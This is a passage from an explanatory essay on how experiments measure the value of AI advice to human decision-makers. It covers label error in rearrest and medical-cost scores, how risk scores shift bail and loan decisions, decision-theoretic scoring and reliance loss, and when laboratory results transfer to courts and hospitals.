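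| Uniform | As above, but a clerk enters one outcome in ten wrongly | 660 | 660 |
| Class-dependent | Police arrest 60% of reoffenders | 420 | 420 |
| Group-dependent | Police arrest 80% of reoffenders in East and 50% in West | 560 | 350 |

A model trained on these labels advises "will reoffend" when more than half of such people have a rearrest on record. The clerk's slips pull the rate towards 50% but never past it, so the advice stays right. With class-dependent error, the model wrongly advises "will not reoffend" in both districts. With group-dependent error, it advises "will reoffend" in East and "will not reoffend" in West, although the risk is the same. Guerdan and colleagues cite research that found group-dependent error in real rearrest labels, because police arrested Black and white people for marijuana violations at different rates.

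### Medical cost and medical need

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was meant to measure patients' need for care, but its label was the total cost of their care in the following year.

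Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among people with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which the researchers attribute to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' need.

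The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulated swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels: total cost, avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer one label to another.

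Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, did little to correct the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by the paper's own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance.

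This case is decision-dependent because enrolment can change both a patient's health and the cost of care. If the programme had quickly made high-scoring patients healthier, their good health would have been weak evidence of whether the scores were right. The researchers therefore checked for such an effect within the same year and ruled out a large one.

### Toxic comments and restaurant meals

Measurement error can be just as large in a task where decisions don't change the outcome, but it is often easier to correct. If a restaurant lists 45 grams of carbohydrate for a dish that contains 60, a laboratory can measure the dish again.

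The toxicity of an online comment is harder to settle, because ratings depend on who the raters are, how much of the conversation they see and how the instructions define toxicity. If most readers find a comment harmless but most members of the group it mentions find it threatening, collecting more ratings will only measure the disagreement more precisely, and somebody will still have to decide whose judgement the label should represent.

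### What a risk score leaves out

Even a perfect measure of reoffending would leave out some of what a judge has to consider. Economists call these considerations omitted payoffs. Detained defendants lose their liberty, find it harder to prepare a defence and may lose their jobs. A judge may therefore agree with a risk score and still have good reason to release a high-risk defendant.

Suppose detention would certainly prevent an offence that the defendant has probability p of committing if released. If the offence would do harm H and detention would do harm C, detention is worthwhile only when

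p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk, and let H be 10 units. Detention would do 3 units of harm to the first defendant, so C is 3 and the judge should detain if the risk exceeds 30%. The second would lose a job and the care of two children, which raises C to 6 and the threshold to 60%. The judge therefore detains the first and releases the second. If the second is later rearrested, an experimenter who scores decisions against rearrest will record a mistake, even though the judge made the right choice given the risk and those values.

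### How seeing a score changes the weight people give to risk

Supporters of risk scores often assume that better predictions lead to better decisions because the judge remains free to balance risk against liberty. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether the score also changes how people weigh the two.

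Green and Chen analyzed data from 2,140 Americans recruited online. Of these, 1,040 judged defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 judged applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, half of the participants saw a model's risk score. Three quarters of participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions, and the rest estimated the risk in 40 cases. Green and Chen gave these tasks to different people because asking participants to estimate risk might have made them give it more weight in their decisions. For each case, they treated the average estimate from people who saw the model's score as the risk perceived by decision-makers who also saw it, and did the same for those who didn't see it.

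In the bail setting, with r standing for perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, the fitted log odds of detention were

without the score: −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: −3.88 + 0.87r

Each extra ten percentage points of perceived risk therefore multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. At a perceived risk of about 42%, the chance of detention was the same with or without the score. Seeing the score lowered that chance by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%.

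The score affected loan decisions differently. Seeing it lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate, but participants rejected about as many applications as before (23.1% compared with 22.1%). At the same perceived risk, the odds of rejection were 2.09 times as high with the score. For example, an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it.

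Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the scores had changed people's estimates of risk but not how they weighed risk in their decisions. Loan rejections would have fallen to 14.9%, compared with 23.2% in the simulation with both changes. In the bail setting, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention for both white and Black defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants seemed unaware of this change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

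The steeper slope in the bail setting may be partly because the score made participants agree more about each defendant. The average estimate would then be closer to each decision-maker's own view, so decisions would follow it more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. Greater agreement cannot easily explain the loan result, where rejections rose at every level of perceived risk.

The experiment also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Measured against rearrest, the share of correct bail decisions rose from 56.7% to 58.4% when participants saw the score. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they report this, because participants were weighing liberty as well as predicting rearrest. Whether the new decisions were better depends on how much weight risk should have against liberty.

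### Doubt that counts as under-reliance

A flawed label also distorts measures of reliance. Of the 1,000 people in one district, 700 reoffend, and police arrest 420 of those 700. The model advises "will not reoffend" for everyone, and a participant who knows how many offences go undetected rejects the advice every time.

| | Scored by rearrest | Scored by reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the advice is right | 580 | 300 |
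| Participant's accuracy | 42% | 70% |
| Rejections that count as under-reliance | 580 | 300 |

In 280 of the 580 cases that the experimenter counts as under-reliance, the participant was right to reject the advice because it was wrong about reoffending. A participant who always followed the advice would be right 58% of the time when judged by rearrest, but 30% of the time when judged by reoffending. Training people to follow this model more closely would therefore raise their laboratory scores, which are based on rearrest, while making them less accurate about reoffending.

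Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on prediction and found that 66 treated the label as if it were the target, gave people and the model the same information, and left out any effect of decisions on outcomes. Of the other six, only one studied measurement error, in a toxicity task, and two studied omitted payoffs. No experiment had tried to separate warranted doubt about a model from dislike of algorithms. Without such evidence, an organisation may press staff who depart from a model's score, as some child protection workers have, to follow a model they have good reason to distrust.

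### What makes a decision wrong

A decision can also turn out badly without being a mistake. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that experimenters should compare a decision with the best choice the participant could have made from the information they had, not with the outcome.

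For that comparison, the experiment has to specify five things. The first is the state, which is the uncertain fact the payoff depends on, and the values it can take. The second is the set of actions the participant can choose from. The third is the signal the participant sees, such as a defendant's record and the model's advice. The fourth is a data-generating model, which gives the probability of each combination of signal and state. The fifth is a scoring rule, which gives the payoff for each action in each state. The experimenter has to tell participants enough about all five for a perfectly rational person to work out the best action.

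Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, use bail as their example. A participant might earn or lose these amounts:

| | Would not reoffend if released | Would reoffend if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Detain | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |

If p is the probability of reoffending, releasing a defendant earns 0.2 − 0.4p on average and detaining one earns 1.5p − 1, so detention pays better only when p is above about 63%. Suppose the experimenter pays participants by this table but reports how often their decisions matched the outcome. That measure treats both kinds of error alike, which implies a threshold of 50%. A participant who releases defendants with a 60% risk is making the choice with the higher average payoff, but the experimenter will count most of those releases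 as errors.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that participants could be uncertain about, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers. The other studies can still show that advice changed decisions or raised accuracy if they assigned the advice at random, but they cannot show that participants decided badly, because participants did not have enough information to find the best decision.

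### Following advice too often and at the wrong times

Once an experiment meets these conditions, researchers can ask why people fall short of the best possible score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

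They define the reliance level as the share of cases in which the person chooses the AI's answer, counting only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 questions that belong to a recognisable type, and on 30% of the other 40. The person follows the AI on 50 questions in the first group and 20 in the second.

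| | Expected right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the AI, the better of the two alone (R₀) | 60 |
| Best possible choice on every question (R) | 76 |
| Best possible result when following the AI 70 times (Rᵐ) | 72 |
| What the person achieves (B) | 62 |

The most that combining the two could add is R − R₀, or 16 right answers. Guo and colleagues measure both losses as shares of that amount:

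reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀) = 4/16 = 25%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀) = 10/16 = 62.5%

The person over-relies on the AI, following it 70 times when 60 would be best. But most of the loss comes from failing to tell the two types of question apart. A warning to trust the AI less would add at most 4 right answers, while learning to recognise the types could add 10.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law school admission test. The original paper had suggested that explanations did not help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow the AI too often, but the resulting reliance loss was far smaller than the discrimination loss from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people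 that even perfect choices between the two would hardly have beaten the AI alone. In a third, on predicting rearrest, people who made their own prediction before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. That may help to explain why making people think first can reduce over-reliance without improving overall accuracy.

These calculations treat the label as the truth. In the rearrest experiment, the ideal decision-maker is therefore the one who best predicts arrests. A participant who correctly predicts an offence that goes undetected adds to the measured loss.

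### When the action changes the state

Guo and colleagues' benchmark also assumes that the state is already fixed when the person acts. A case's features and its correct answer come from one probability distribution, which the person's final choice does not affect. This assumption holds for a plate of food and for guessing whether a past defendant was rearrested.

The same assumption can reverse the benchmark in a hospital. In the earlier example, 50% of patients with a complication die without treatment and 10% die with it, but the records show only the 10% because doctors treated them all. Suppose a death counts as a loss of 100 units and the burden of treatment as a loss of 20.

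| | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death fixed at the recorded 10% | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 |
| Risk of death depends on treatment | 10 + 20 = 30 | 50 |

Treating saves 20 units per patient. With the risk held fixed, however, the ideal decision-maker withholds treatment, and a participant who treats appears to lose 20 units per patient.

The remedy is to replace the single state with the two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), so that the payoff depends on the outcome under the chosen action. If v is the signal and S the scoring rule, the best action a is the one with the highest value of

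E[S(a, Y(a)) | v]

The data-generating model then has to give the risk under each action. Participants also need to know how much their choice affects the outcome. Hullman and colleagues use an invented study to show how an experiment can leave this unclear. In it, people decide whether to vote in a simulated election without being told that their votes have no effect on the result.

Archived cases record only one of the two outcomes for each person. With invented cases, an experimenter can set both risks and draw the outcome after the participant has chosen. Hullman and colleagues mention games like this, in which a player decides whether to buy equipment and the result depends on the purchase. For real patients, the experimenter needs a credible estimate of both risks, ideally from a randomized trial.

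The experimenter needs even more information in the bail example, because the payoffs penalise detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Scoring a decision to detain therefore requires knowing what that person would have done if released. With a trial that randomised detention, the experimenter could estimate the average rate of reoffending among people if released, but could not score an individual decision.

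### Scoring without a perfect label

Scoring requires some label, and an imperfect one is better than none, but experimenters can use more than one. A child protection agency may record whether it confirmed an allegation, whether another call followed, whether the child went into foster care and whether the child went to hospital. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one such label and testing it against the others. A finding about reliance is more convincing if it holds for all of these labels than for only one.

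Agreement between labels is weaker evidence when the labels share a source of error. Someone who reoffends without being caught has neither a rearrest nor a conviction, so adding convictions as a second label would not reveal the missing offences. Statistical methods such as latent class analysis can estimate an unseen target from several labels, but the standard version assumes that the labels are unrelated once the target is known, which is not true of rearrests and convictions.

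Sensitivity analysis can also show how much error it would take to change a conclusion. In the district where 700 of 1,000 people reoffend, a model trained on rearrests gives the right advice only if police arrest more than 500 (about 71%) of the 700. The experimenter can then ask whether police are likely to arrest that many.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues called the Oracle Test in a 2018 paper on child protection. The test is to suppose that a model predicts the label perfectly and ask what worries would remain. It needs no data, but it can reveal only problems that somebody thinks of, so it helps to ask the people who make the decisions and the people affected by them. A perfect forecast of medical costs would still underrate the needs of Black patients. A perfect forecast of rearrest would still miss undetected offences, and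 a judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty. For the plate of food, the remaining worry is whether the listed amount of carbohydrate is right, which a food laboratory can check.

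## What must hold for a laboratory result to carry over

An experimenter can calculate the value of advice about a meal once a food laboratory has checked the carbohydrate figures. The same calculation for a court or a hospital needs a quantity that experiments on archived cases cannot provide.

### When decisions cannot change the outcome

Let D(1) be the decision a person makes with advice and D(0) the decision the same person would make without it. If Y is an outcome that no decision can change, and π(D, Y) is the payoff, the average gain from the advice is

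E[π(D(1), Y)] − E[π(D(0), Y)]

The outcome Y is the same with or without the advice, so an experimenter who assigns advice by coin toss and knows the payoffs can calculate the gain from advice using people's decisions and the labels.

Suppose 1,000 commuters in different towns decide whether to carry an umbrella, and it rains on 300 of them. As before, carrying one gains 4 units of comfort in rain and loses 1 unit otherwise. Without a forecast, 400 people carry umbrellas and it rains on 150 of them, so the total is 150 × 4 − 250 × 1 = 350 units. With a forecast, 350 carry umbrellas and it rains on 250 of them, so the total is 250 × 4 − 100 × 1 = 900 units. The forecast adds 550 units.

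### When decisions change the outcome

Now suppose the decision is whether to treat a patient, and Y records a harm such as death, so lower values are better. The number in brackets indicates whether the doctor saw advice in D(1) and D(0), but whether the patient received treatment in Y(1) and Y(0).

The derivation assumes full mediation, which means that advice affects the outcome only by changing the decision. A patient's outcome is then Y(D(1)) if the doctor sees the advice and Y(D(0)) if not. Because D is either 0 or 1,

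Y(D) = Y(0) + D × (Y(1) − Y(0))

Subtracting the outcome without advice from the outcome with it gives

Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)) = (D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0))

The term D(1) − D(0) is 1 for a patient whom the advice moves into treatment, −1 for one whom it moves out, and 0 for everyone else. The average effect of advice on outcomes is therefore

E[(D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0))]

= E[D(1) − D(0)] × E[Y(1) − Y(0)] + Cov(D(1) − D(0), Y(1) − Y(0))

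The average effect of advice on outcomes equals the average change in treatment decisions times the average effect of treatment, plus the covariance between the change in decisions and the effect of treatment. The covariance is zero if the patients whose treatment decisions change because of the advice respond to treatment like everyone else.

Suppose advice adds 100 of 1,000 patients to those treated and removes none, and that treatment would lower the risk of harm by an average of 10 percentage points across all 1,000.

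| Per 1,000 patients | Moved patients are typical | Moved patients gain more | Moved patients gain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients moved into treatment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average reduction in risk among them | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Harms avoided according to the two averages | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correction from the covariance | 0 | +20 | −10 |
| Harms actually avoided | 10 | 30 | 0 |

An experiment in which doctors judge archived cases would produce identical data in all three situations. It can show that advice changes the treatment decision for 100 patients, but not how treatment would affect them. Even if the average effect of treatment is known and treatment never harms anyone, the advice could prevent anywhere from 0 to 100 harms, because those 100 patients might get all of the benefit of treatment or none of it.

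Advice can also affect outcomes when it leaves the number of treated patients unchanged. If treatment would lower the risk of harm by 0.30 for each of 100 patients and by 0.05 for each of another 100, advice that moves the first group into treatment and the second group out avoids 30 harms and causes 5. The average change in decisions is zero, so the net reduction of 25 harms comes entirely from the covariance between the change in decisions and the benefit of treatment.

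Experimenters can better estimate how advice affects patient outcomes by measuring how it changes treatment decisions for each type of patient, then multiplying each change by the treatment's effect on that type in a clinical trial. This works as long as doctors do not choose which patients of the same type to treat using unrecorded information that also predicts who will benefit.

### Full mediation and its limits

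Raji and colleagues defend full mediation, the assumption that advice affects outcomes only through the recorded decision, by arguing that telling someone a risk is 80% cannot improve an outcome until somebody acts on it. The assumption can still fail if researchers don't record every action that matters. A doctor who sees a high score might prescribe the same treatment but visit the patient more often. The advice would then help the patient even though the recorded decision had not changed.

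The formula also assumes that one patient's outcome does not depend on decisions about others. If a ward has no spare beds, moving 100 patients into treatment means 100 others go untreated.

Raji and colleagues want evaluators to measure how a system changes decisions separately from how those decisions change outcomes. If a tool changes hardly any decisions, its developers should look at how people use it. If it changes many decisions but outcomes don't improve, they should look at the treatment or at who receives it. Comparing only outcomes before and after deployment doesn't show which problem a tool has.

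Research on bail usually covers only one of the two links. Laboratory studies measure how risk scores change decisions, while economists comparing strict and lenient judges estimate what detention does to defendants, often without data on risk scores. New York City publishes detailed evaluations of its pretrial tool but not how judges' release decisions vary with the score. Multiplying the average effect from one kind of study by the average effect from the other assumes that the two effects are uncorrelated across defendants.

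### Four premises

Anyone who argues from a laboratory result to a benefit in a working institution relies on four premises:

1. Same response: people respond to the advice alike in both places.
2. Same errors: the advice is wrong as often on the institution's cases as on the laboratory's.
3. Faithful label: the label stands for what the institution cares about.
4. Known effect: the institution knows what the decision does to the cases that the advice moves.

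If no decision can change the outcome and the payoffs are known, the argument does not need the known-effect premise.

The same-response premise fails if, for example, hospital doctors act on the advice half as often as the participants did. The advice then moves 50 patients instead of 100 and, if those patients are typical, avoids 5 harms instead of 10. Recruiting doctors for the experiment may not be enough to prevent this. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), a paper on survey experiments, points out that an experimental effect can differ from the real one even when the people, treatments and outcomes are the same. The effect also depends on the comparison group, because advice that helps someone working alone may add little for a doctor who already consults colleagues.

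The same-errors premise can fail badly. Raji and colleagues cite a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported AUC was above 0.80, but when outside researchers tested it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis. The two figures measure different things and don't contradict each other, but a hospital that relied on the AUC would not have expected so many missed cases. The model also raised so many false alarms that staff began to distrust it and tire of its alerts. A failure of the same-errors premise can thus undermine the same-response premise.

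A change in the error rate can turn useful advice into harmful advice even if people respond to it in exactly the same way. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time on their own. With advice, they accept 90% of right answers and reject 40% of wrong ones. If the advice is right in 80% of laboratory cases, their accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

If it is right in only 60% of the institution's cases, their accuracy is

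0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

The advice adds five percentage points in the laboratory and takes away five in use.

If the label does not faithfully measure what matters, a real improvement in the laboratory can be at the wrong task. For instance, if medical costs are used to measure need, an interface that helps doctors predict costs might lead them to underrate Black patients' needs more consistently than before.

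The known-effect premise is the hardest to satisfy, because even good evidence about a decision may concern the wrong people. A clinical trial estimates the average effect of a treatment on the patients who enrolled, but advice mostly changes the treatment of patients doctors were undecided about. Comparisons between judges have a similar limitation. They estimate the effect of detention on defendants whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release, but a risk score might lead judges to detain someone whom all of them would otherwise have released.

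### Matching the laboratory task to the real one

Most experiments assume at least two of these premises. Guerdan and colleagues started from the survey by Lai and colleagues, added papers from 2022 and recent preprints, and left out studies focused on language tasks. Of the resulting 72 experiments, 66 assumed that the label equals the target, that the human has no information beyond the model's inputs, and that decisions do not affect outcomes.

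The six exceptions include two house-price experiments that gave people information the model lacked and one experiment on selection bias in hiring. None of the 72 manipulated the effect of decisions on outcomes or examined several sources of error together.

Guerdan and colleagues propose a rule an institution can use to decide which findings to trust. It first works out whether its decisions can change the outcome, then asks people who know the field which sources of error are likely, and finally looks for experiments that used a similar kind of task. Guerdan and colleagues apply the rule to an experiment by Park and colleagues, who tested whether people count jellybeans better when the AI's estimate appears after a delay. No guess changes the number of jellybeans, so Guerdan and colleagues expect the finding to carry over best to settings with little measurement error, little private information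 and no intervention effects. Estimating forest cover from satellite images is one of their examples of a real task where decisions don't affect the outcome.

By the same rule, they expect Green and Chen's experiments on archived defendants to carry over to lending, hiring and bail. But in those experiments, as in the nutrition task, the participants' decisions did not affect the outcomes. The table shows how much a court would learn from the experiments on defendants and from the nutrition task, in which participants named the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

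| Premise | Archived rearrest task | Nutrition task |
|---|---|---|
| Same response | Same subject as in court, but nobody goes to jail | Different subject, and nobody goes to jail |
| Same errors | Errors can be counted only for released defendants | Errors can be counted for every meal, but the model is unrelated to the court's |
| Faithful label | Same doubtful label as in court | Label can be checked, but says nothing about rearrest |
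| Known effect | No evidence | No evidence |

The archived task has a clear advantage only in its subject.

A defender of the rule can reply that the subject matters a great deal, because people bring beliefs about crime, punishment and liberty to a bail case that they do not bring to a task about meals. Green and Chen found that a risk score made bail decisions more sensitive to risk, but made loan decisions stricter at every level of risk. A researcher would be very unlikely to find either pattern in a task about jellybeans. A model trained on data about released defendants is also likely to make the kinds of mistakes that a court's model makes, so participants encounter realistic errors.

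This is a good argument for choosing a matching task to study how people respond, but it does not help with the known-effect premise. For some questions, the unmatched task is better. For instance, an experimenter can accurately measure whether people make good use of private information in a task about meals, but not in one about defendants from archived cases.

Guerdan and colleagues derive the rule from their causal diagram, without comparing laboratory findings with results in institutions. A direct test would use one design, such as making people answer before they see the advice, on several tasks of each kind. If the rule is right, the result on one task should predict results on tasks of the same kind better than results on tasks of a different kind.

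The experiments already described give mixed evidence for the rule. Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance on nutrition advice but did not reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients, which fits the rule. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed a rearrest experiment and found that making a first guess brought people closer to following the AI the right number of times, which resembles the nutrition result. These tasks differ in so many other ways that neither comparison is a fair test.

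### Transportability

Computer scientists have a formal theory of when an experimental result carries over. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that discussions of the subject list "threats", or things that might go wrong, but seldom state the assumptions that would justify the transfer. They argue that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because threats are safer to cite.

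They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from three things: experiments in the old population, ordinary records from the old population, and ordinary records from the new one. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the results for each age group in Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

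P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is the age group, and the star marks New York.

The formula can give the wrong answer if z is the wrong characteristic. Suppose the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and skills differ between the cities. If the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the results need reweighting. If New Yorkers are the same age but learned the language earlier, the results should stay as they are, because language skill itself doesn't affect how people respond. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

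In the example of the thousand defendants with identical records, participants follow the AI advice less often when they notice the warning sign. Their predictions are right for 54% of archived defendants with the sign and 74% of those without it. But the sign appears in half of the court's cases and only a tenth of the archive's.

| | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|
| Measured on archived cases | 72% |
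| Reweighted by how often the advice is right in court | 62% |
| Reweighted by how many defendants in court show the sign | 64% |
| True accuracy for all defendants | 64% |

Reweighting by the sign gives the right answer because the sign accounts for the difference between the archive and the court. Among defendants with the sign, those released and those detained are alike, and the same is true among those without it. Correcting only for how often the advice is wrong leaves an error, because people respond differently to wrong advice depending on whether they see the sign. Reweighting by the sign can be done without the missing outcomes, but somebody has to notice the sign and count how many defendants in court show it.

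Pearl and Bareinboim track such differences by drawing a causal diagram and adding a square that points to each quantity whose causes might differ between the two places. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. Some differences are harmless. For example, if two cities differ only in how often people choose a treatment, its effect still carries over, because the experimenter assigned the treatment at random.

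A more basic difference between a laboratory with archived cases and a hospital is that only the hospital's diagram has an arrow from the decision to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim mostly assume that the two places share a diagram, but note that an analyst can start from the diagram of the new place and mark each difference with a square. Here the square would point directly at the patient's outcome. The laboratory provides no information about how treatment affects patients, so the hospital has to learn this from its own patients or from a trial elsewhere.

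If nothing influenced both the decision and the outcome, the hospital could predict deaths from two sources. It would take from the laboratory the share of patients that doctors treat when given advice, and from its own records the death rates of treated and untreated patients. In the hospital whose doctors treated all 200 patients with a complication and nobody else, 10% of treated patients and 12% of untreated patients died. From these rates, the hospital would predict that treating 100 more patients prevents two deaths. But the complication influenced both treatment and death, and the hospital has never treated anyone without it, so its records contain no evidence about how treatment would affect those 100 patients.

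Diagrams with many variables are harder to judge by eye. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) presents a procedure that decides, for any such diagram, whether an effect is transportable. An institution still has to supply the diagram, including the squares.

### Carrying over only the direction of an effect

*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* describes a political science framework, by Egami and Hartman, that divides the problem differently. It separates whether a finding holds for other populations, contexts, treatments and outcomes. The same-response premise concerns populations and contexts. Advice that errs more often is in effect a different treatment. A faithful label concerns outcomes, and so does the known-effect premise, because an archived experiment measures the participant's decision, while a hospital cares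 about the patient's health.

Egami and Hartman also distinguish between carrying over the size of an effect and carrying over only its sign (positive or negative), which requires weaker assumptions. In the hospital example, advice cannot increase the number of harms if it moves nobody out of treatment and treatment does not harm the patients the advice moves into it. The hospital does not need to know how many patients the advice moves or how much each gains.

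In the example with yes-or-no questions, the sign depends on how often the advice is right. People are right 75% of the time alone, and with advice that is right in a share a of cases their accuracy is

a × 90% + (1 − a) × 40%

This exceeds 75% whenever a is above 70%. An institution that is unsure whether its model is right 75% or 90% of the time can still conclude that the advice helps, provided people respond to it as they did in the laboratory.

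We cannot tell whether advice reduces or increases harm from the average effect of treatment alone. A treatment that lowers risk by 0.10 on average might raise it by 0.05 for the 100 patients who receive it because of the advice, causing five additional harms.

Researchers can make a claim about the sign of an effect more credible by varying the experiment. They might test an interface with students and judges, with accurate and inaccurate models, and with high and low stakes. If it reduces over-reliance every time, it probably does so in other settings within that range. But however varied a set of archived tasks is, the decisions made in them can't affect the outcomes, so a court, whose decisions can, would fall outside the range in that respect.

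### Inventing both outcomes

Experimenters can build the missing effect into a laboratory task by inventing patients and setting each one's risk with and without treatment. They can then measure the covariance, which cannot be measured from archived cases. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by 0.40 for 200 of 1,000 patients and by 0.025 for the other 800, an average reduction of 0.10. The experimenter compares two ways of presenting the same advice.

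| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| High-benefit patients moved into treatment | 60 | 30 |
| Low-benefit patients moved into treatment | 40 | 120 |
| All patients moved | 100 | 150 |
| Harms avoided | 25 | 15 |

An experimenter who only counted changed decisions would conclude that interface B had the larger effect, but interface A avoids more harm.

Experimenters could also train the model on records from imaginary doctors who treated the sickest patients, and see whether participants notice that its forecasts are too optimistic. They could hide the outcomes of some decisions, as happens in court, and test whether people still learn when to overrule the advice. Either experiment would begin to fill the gap that Guerdan and colleagues found in the 72 studies.

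The results would depend on the risks invented for the imaginary patients. If the patients who benefit most are harder to recognise in a hospital than in the experiment, interface A may have no advantage there. Experimenters can reduce this problem by taking the risks from a randomised trial of a real treatment, but they would still need evidence that doctors respond to imaginary patients as they do to real ones.

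### A nutrition aid

The argument is easiest to complete for an app that tells people which ingredient on their plate has the most carbohydrate. No answer changes the carbohydrate content, and the developer can check the labels, so only the same-response and same-errors premises remain to be shown.

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows why the developer should check the same-errors premise. Their simulated AI was right on 75% of questions, and making people think before they saw its advice barely changed overall accuracy. The table applies the reweighting formula to their results, assuming people would respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment.

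| Share of questions on which the AI is right | Accuracy with immediate advice | Accuracy with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 51% |
| 75% (the experiment) | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% |

Forced thinking helps with a poor model and hurts with a good one. The two designs perform equally well when the AI is right on about 79% of questions, a rough figure calculated from rounded averages. Developers whose models fall on opposite sides of that figure would therefore have reason to choose opposite designs. People might also learn to trust the better model more, and then the same-response premise would fail too.

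A diabetes clinic that wants to lower patients' blood sugar needs to know whether better answers change what patients eat, and how much those changes help.

### Bail

For a court considering a risk score, all four premises are in doubt. Online participants are not judges, the archive leaves out detained defendants, and rearrest misses undetected offences. The effect of detention on the defendants whose treatment the score would change is also unknown.

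Green and Chen's results show that a risk score's effect on the number of people detained depends on which defendants a court sees. Suppose a court had 1,000 defendants with a perceived risk of 30% and 1,000 with a perceived risk of 60%, and its judges responded to the score as the study's participants did. The score would lead to 63 more releases in the first group and 87 more detentions in the second, so the total number detained would rise by only 24.

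If the perceived risks are accurate and detention prevents every offence, the releases would add about 19 offences and the detentions would prevent about 52, for a net reduction of 33. But if the 87 newly detained defendants would have reoffended at a rate of only 20%, detaining them would prevent about 17 offences. The changes would then put 24 more people in jail and add about two offences overall. Neither calculation includes the effects of detention on people's jobs and families, or on their behaviour after release.

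### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

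These figures compare the AI working alone with physicians working alone. They show how accurate the advice might be, but not how physicians would change their decisions in response, which even an ordinary advice experiment measures. Physicians who rejected much of the advice would gain far less than the difference in accuracy suggests.

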